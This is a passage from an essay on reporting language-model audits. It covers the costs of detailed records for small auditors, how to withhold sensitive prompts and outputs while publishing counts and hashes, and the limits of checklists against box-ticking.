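The pilot is small, and a single person did the scoring. For two of the agent papers, that person read only the abstract and the project's online documentation, so their scores may be too low. A low score doesn't mean the evaluation was done badly, because the researchers may have worked carefully and left out the details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements about how any evaluation was run.

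AgentBench, one of the three papers with a full breakdown, shows that auditors could publish similar counts. For each test environment, it reports how often tasks ended because the model used an invalid format, chose an invalid action, or exceeded the limit on text or steps. These categories closely match the malformed outputs of a black-box audit.

### The cost for small auditors

A long list of fields could put small organisations at a disadvantage, especially those with only a few days with a model. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritise.

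Much of the record takes little effort to produce if the software writes it during the run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added their file to two existing agent programs with about 30 lines of code each, although they describe the additions as unfit for production use. The checks take more effort. In the invented audit, the positive control adds 30 requests to the planned 800. If two people each label 140 outputs to check the scorer, at a minute per output, they spend nearly five hours in total.

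The largest expense is a sample big enough for a definite verdict. The record reveals this expense but doesn't cause it. An auditor who can't afford such a sample can still publish an inconclusive result, and someone else can extend it with new sheets.

An auditor short of time should first save whatever nobody can recover later: the dated plan, the exact version and settings, every raw reply, and the provider's codes. Intervals, worst-case bounds and corrections for scorer errors can wait because other people can calculate them from the rows. Publishing 800 rows with no interval is therefore more useful to a careful reader than publishing only the interval.

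### Prompts and outputs that must stay private

Auditors sometimes have good reasons not to publish everything. If test prompts become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later results will look too good. An audit of dangerous capabilities may produce instructions that nobody should distribute. Outputs can also contain personal data or a client's business information.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators withhold sensitive details if sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the evaluation, but still report the method, the system's configuration, the uncertainty and the limitations. Staufer and colleagues likewise suggest redaction, which lets readers see that something is missing.

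Almost none of the statistics in the record require the text itself. The file can identify each prompt by a number, and the clustering and pairing calculations will still work.

| What the auditor withholds | What the auditor can publish instead | What readers still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that are still in use | A number and topic for each prompt, results by prompt, and a few examples that the auditor has retired | Whether the other prompts are ambiguous or wrong |
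| Hazardous outputs | Status, finish reason and score of each completion, and an outside expert's labels for a random sample | Whether the scorer judged the rest correctly |
| Outputs with personal or business data | The same rows, with redacted excerpts | Whether the removed passages change the meaning |

The last column can matter a great deal. For example, only a comparison with their source revealed the faulty questions in Nusrat's study. If the prompts must stay secret, a person outside the audit team should read them under a confidentiality agreement, and the record should include that person's name and the number of prompts they read.

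The auditor can also publish a *hash* of each withheld text, a short string that a program calculates from it. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash, so a reviewer who gets access a year later can confirm that the files haven't changed since the audit. This doesn't prove that the files were genuine in the first place. Short outputs also need a secret random string added before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could calculate the hash of a likely output such as "incorrect" and look for it in the published list.

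### The risk of box-ticking

Critics of checklists warn that people fill them in without thinking. Experts raised this concern while Feuerriegel and colleagues were developing theirs, which is partly why the team cut it from 29 candidate items to 14. The team accepts that authors can game any checklist, but says that, in their experience as reviewers and supervisors, papers frequently omit even essentials such as the model version and the prompts, and a short list would at least prevent such oversights.

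This reply is reasonable for omissions, but a complete form can still describe a bad audit. Staufer and colleagues score only how thoroughly a report covers each item, so a report that says there was no review and justifies this gets full marks for that item. The program that checks Moghadasi and Ghaderi's files would accept a temperature of 999, because it tests only whether the entry is a number.

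The proposed record offers some protection against careless reporting because a program can check its entries against one another. The program can test whether the four outcomes add up to the number of requested completions, whether each rate matches its numerator and denominator, whether the rows reproduce the interval, and whether the label follows from the rule. A carelessly completed record will probably fail at least one of these tests. A simple check of this kind revealed the seventh refusal in Mizan that the paper did not account for.

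A record's numbers can be consistent even if the prompts were poor or the auditor made up the results. Staufer and colleagues point out that other fields deal with false reports through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. For language model audits, the most direct test is for someone else to send the same prompts to the same endpoint. This works only while the provider still serves that version of the model, so outside checks should begin soon after publication.
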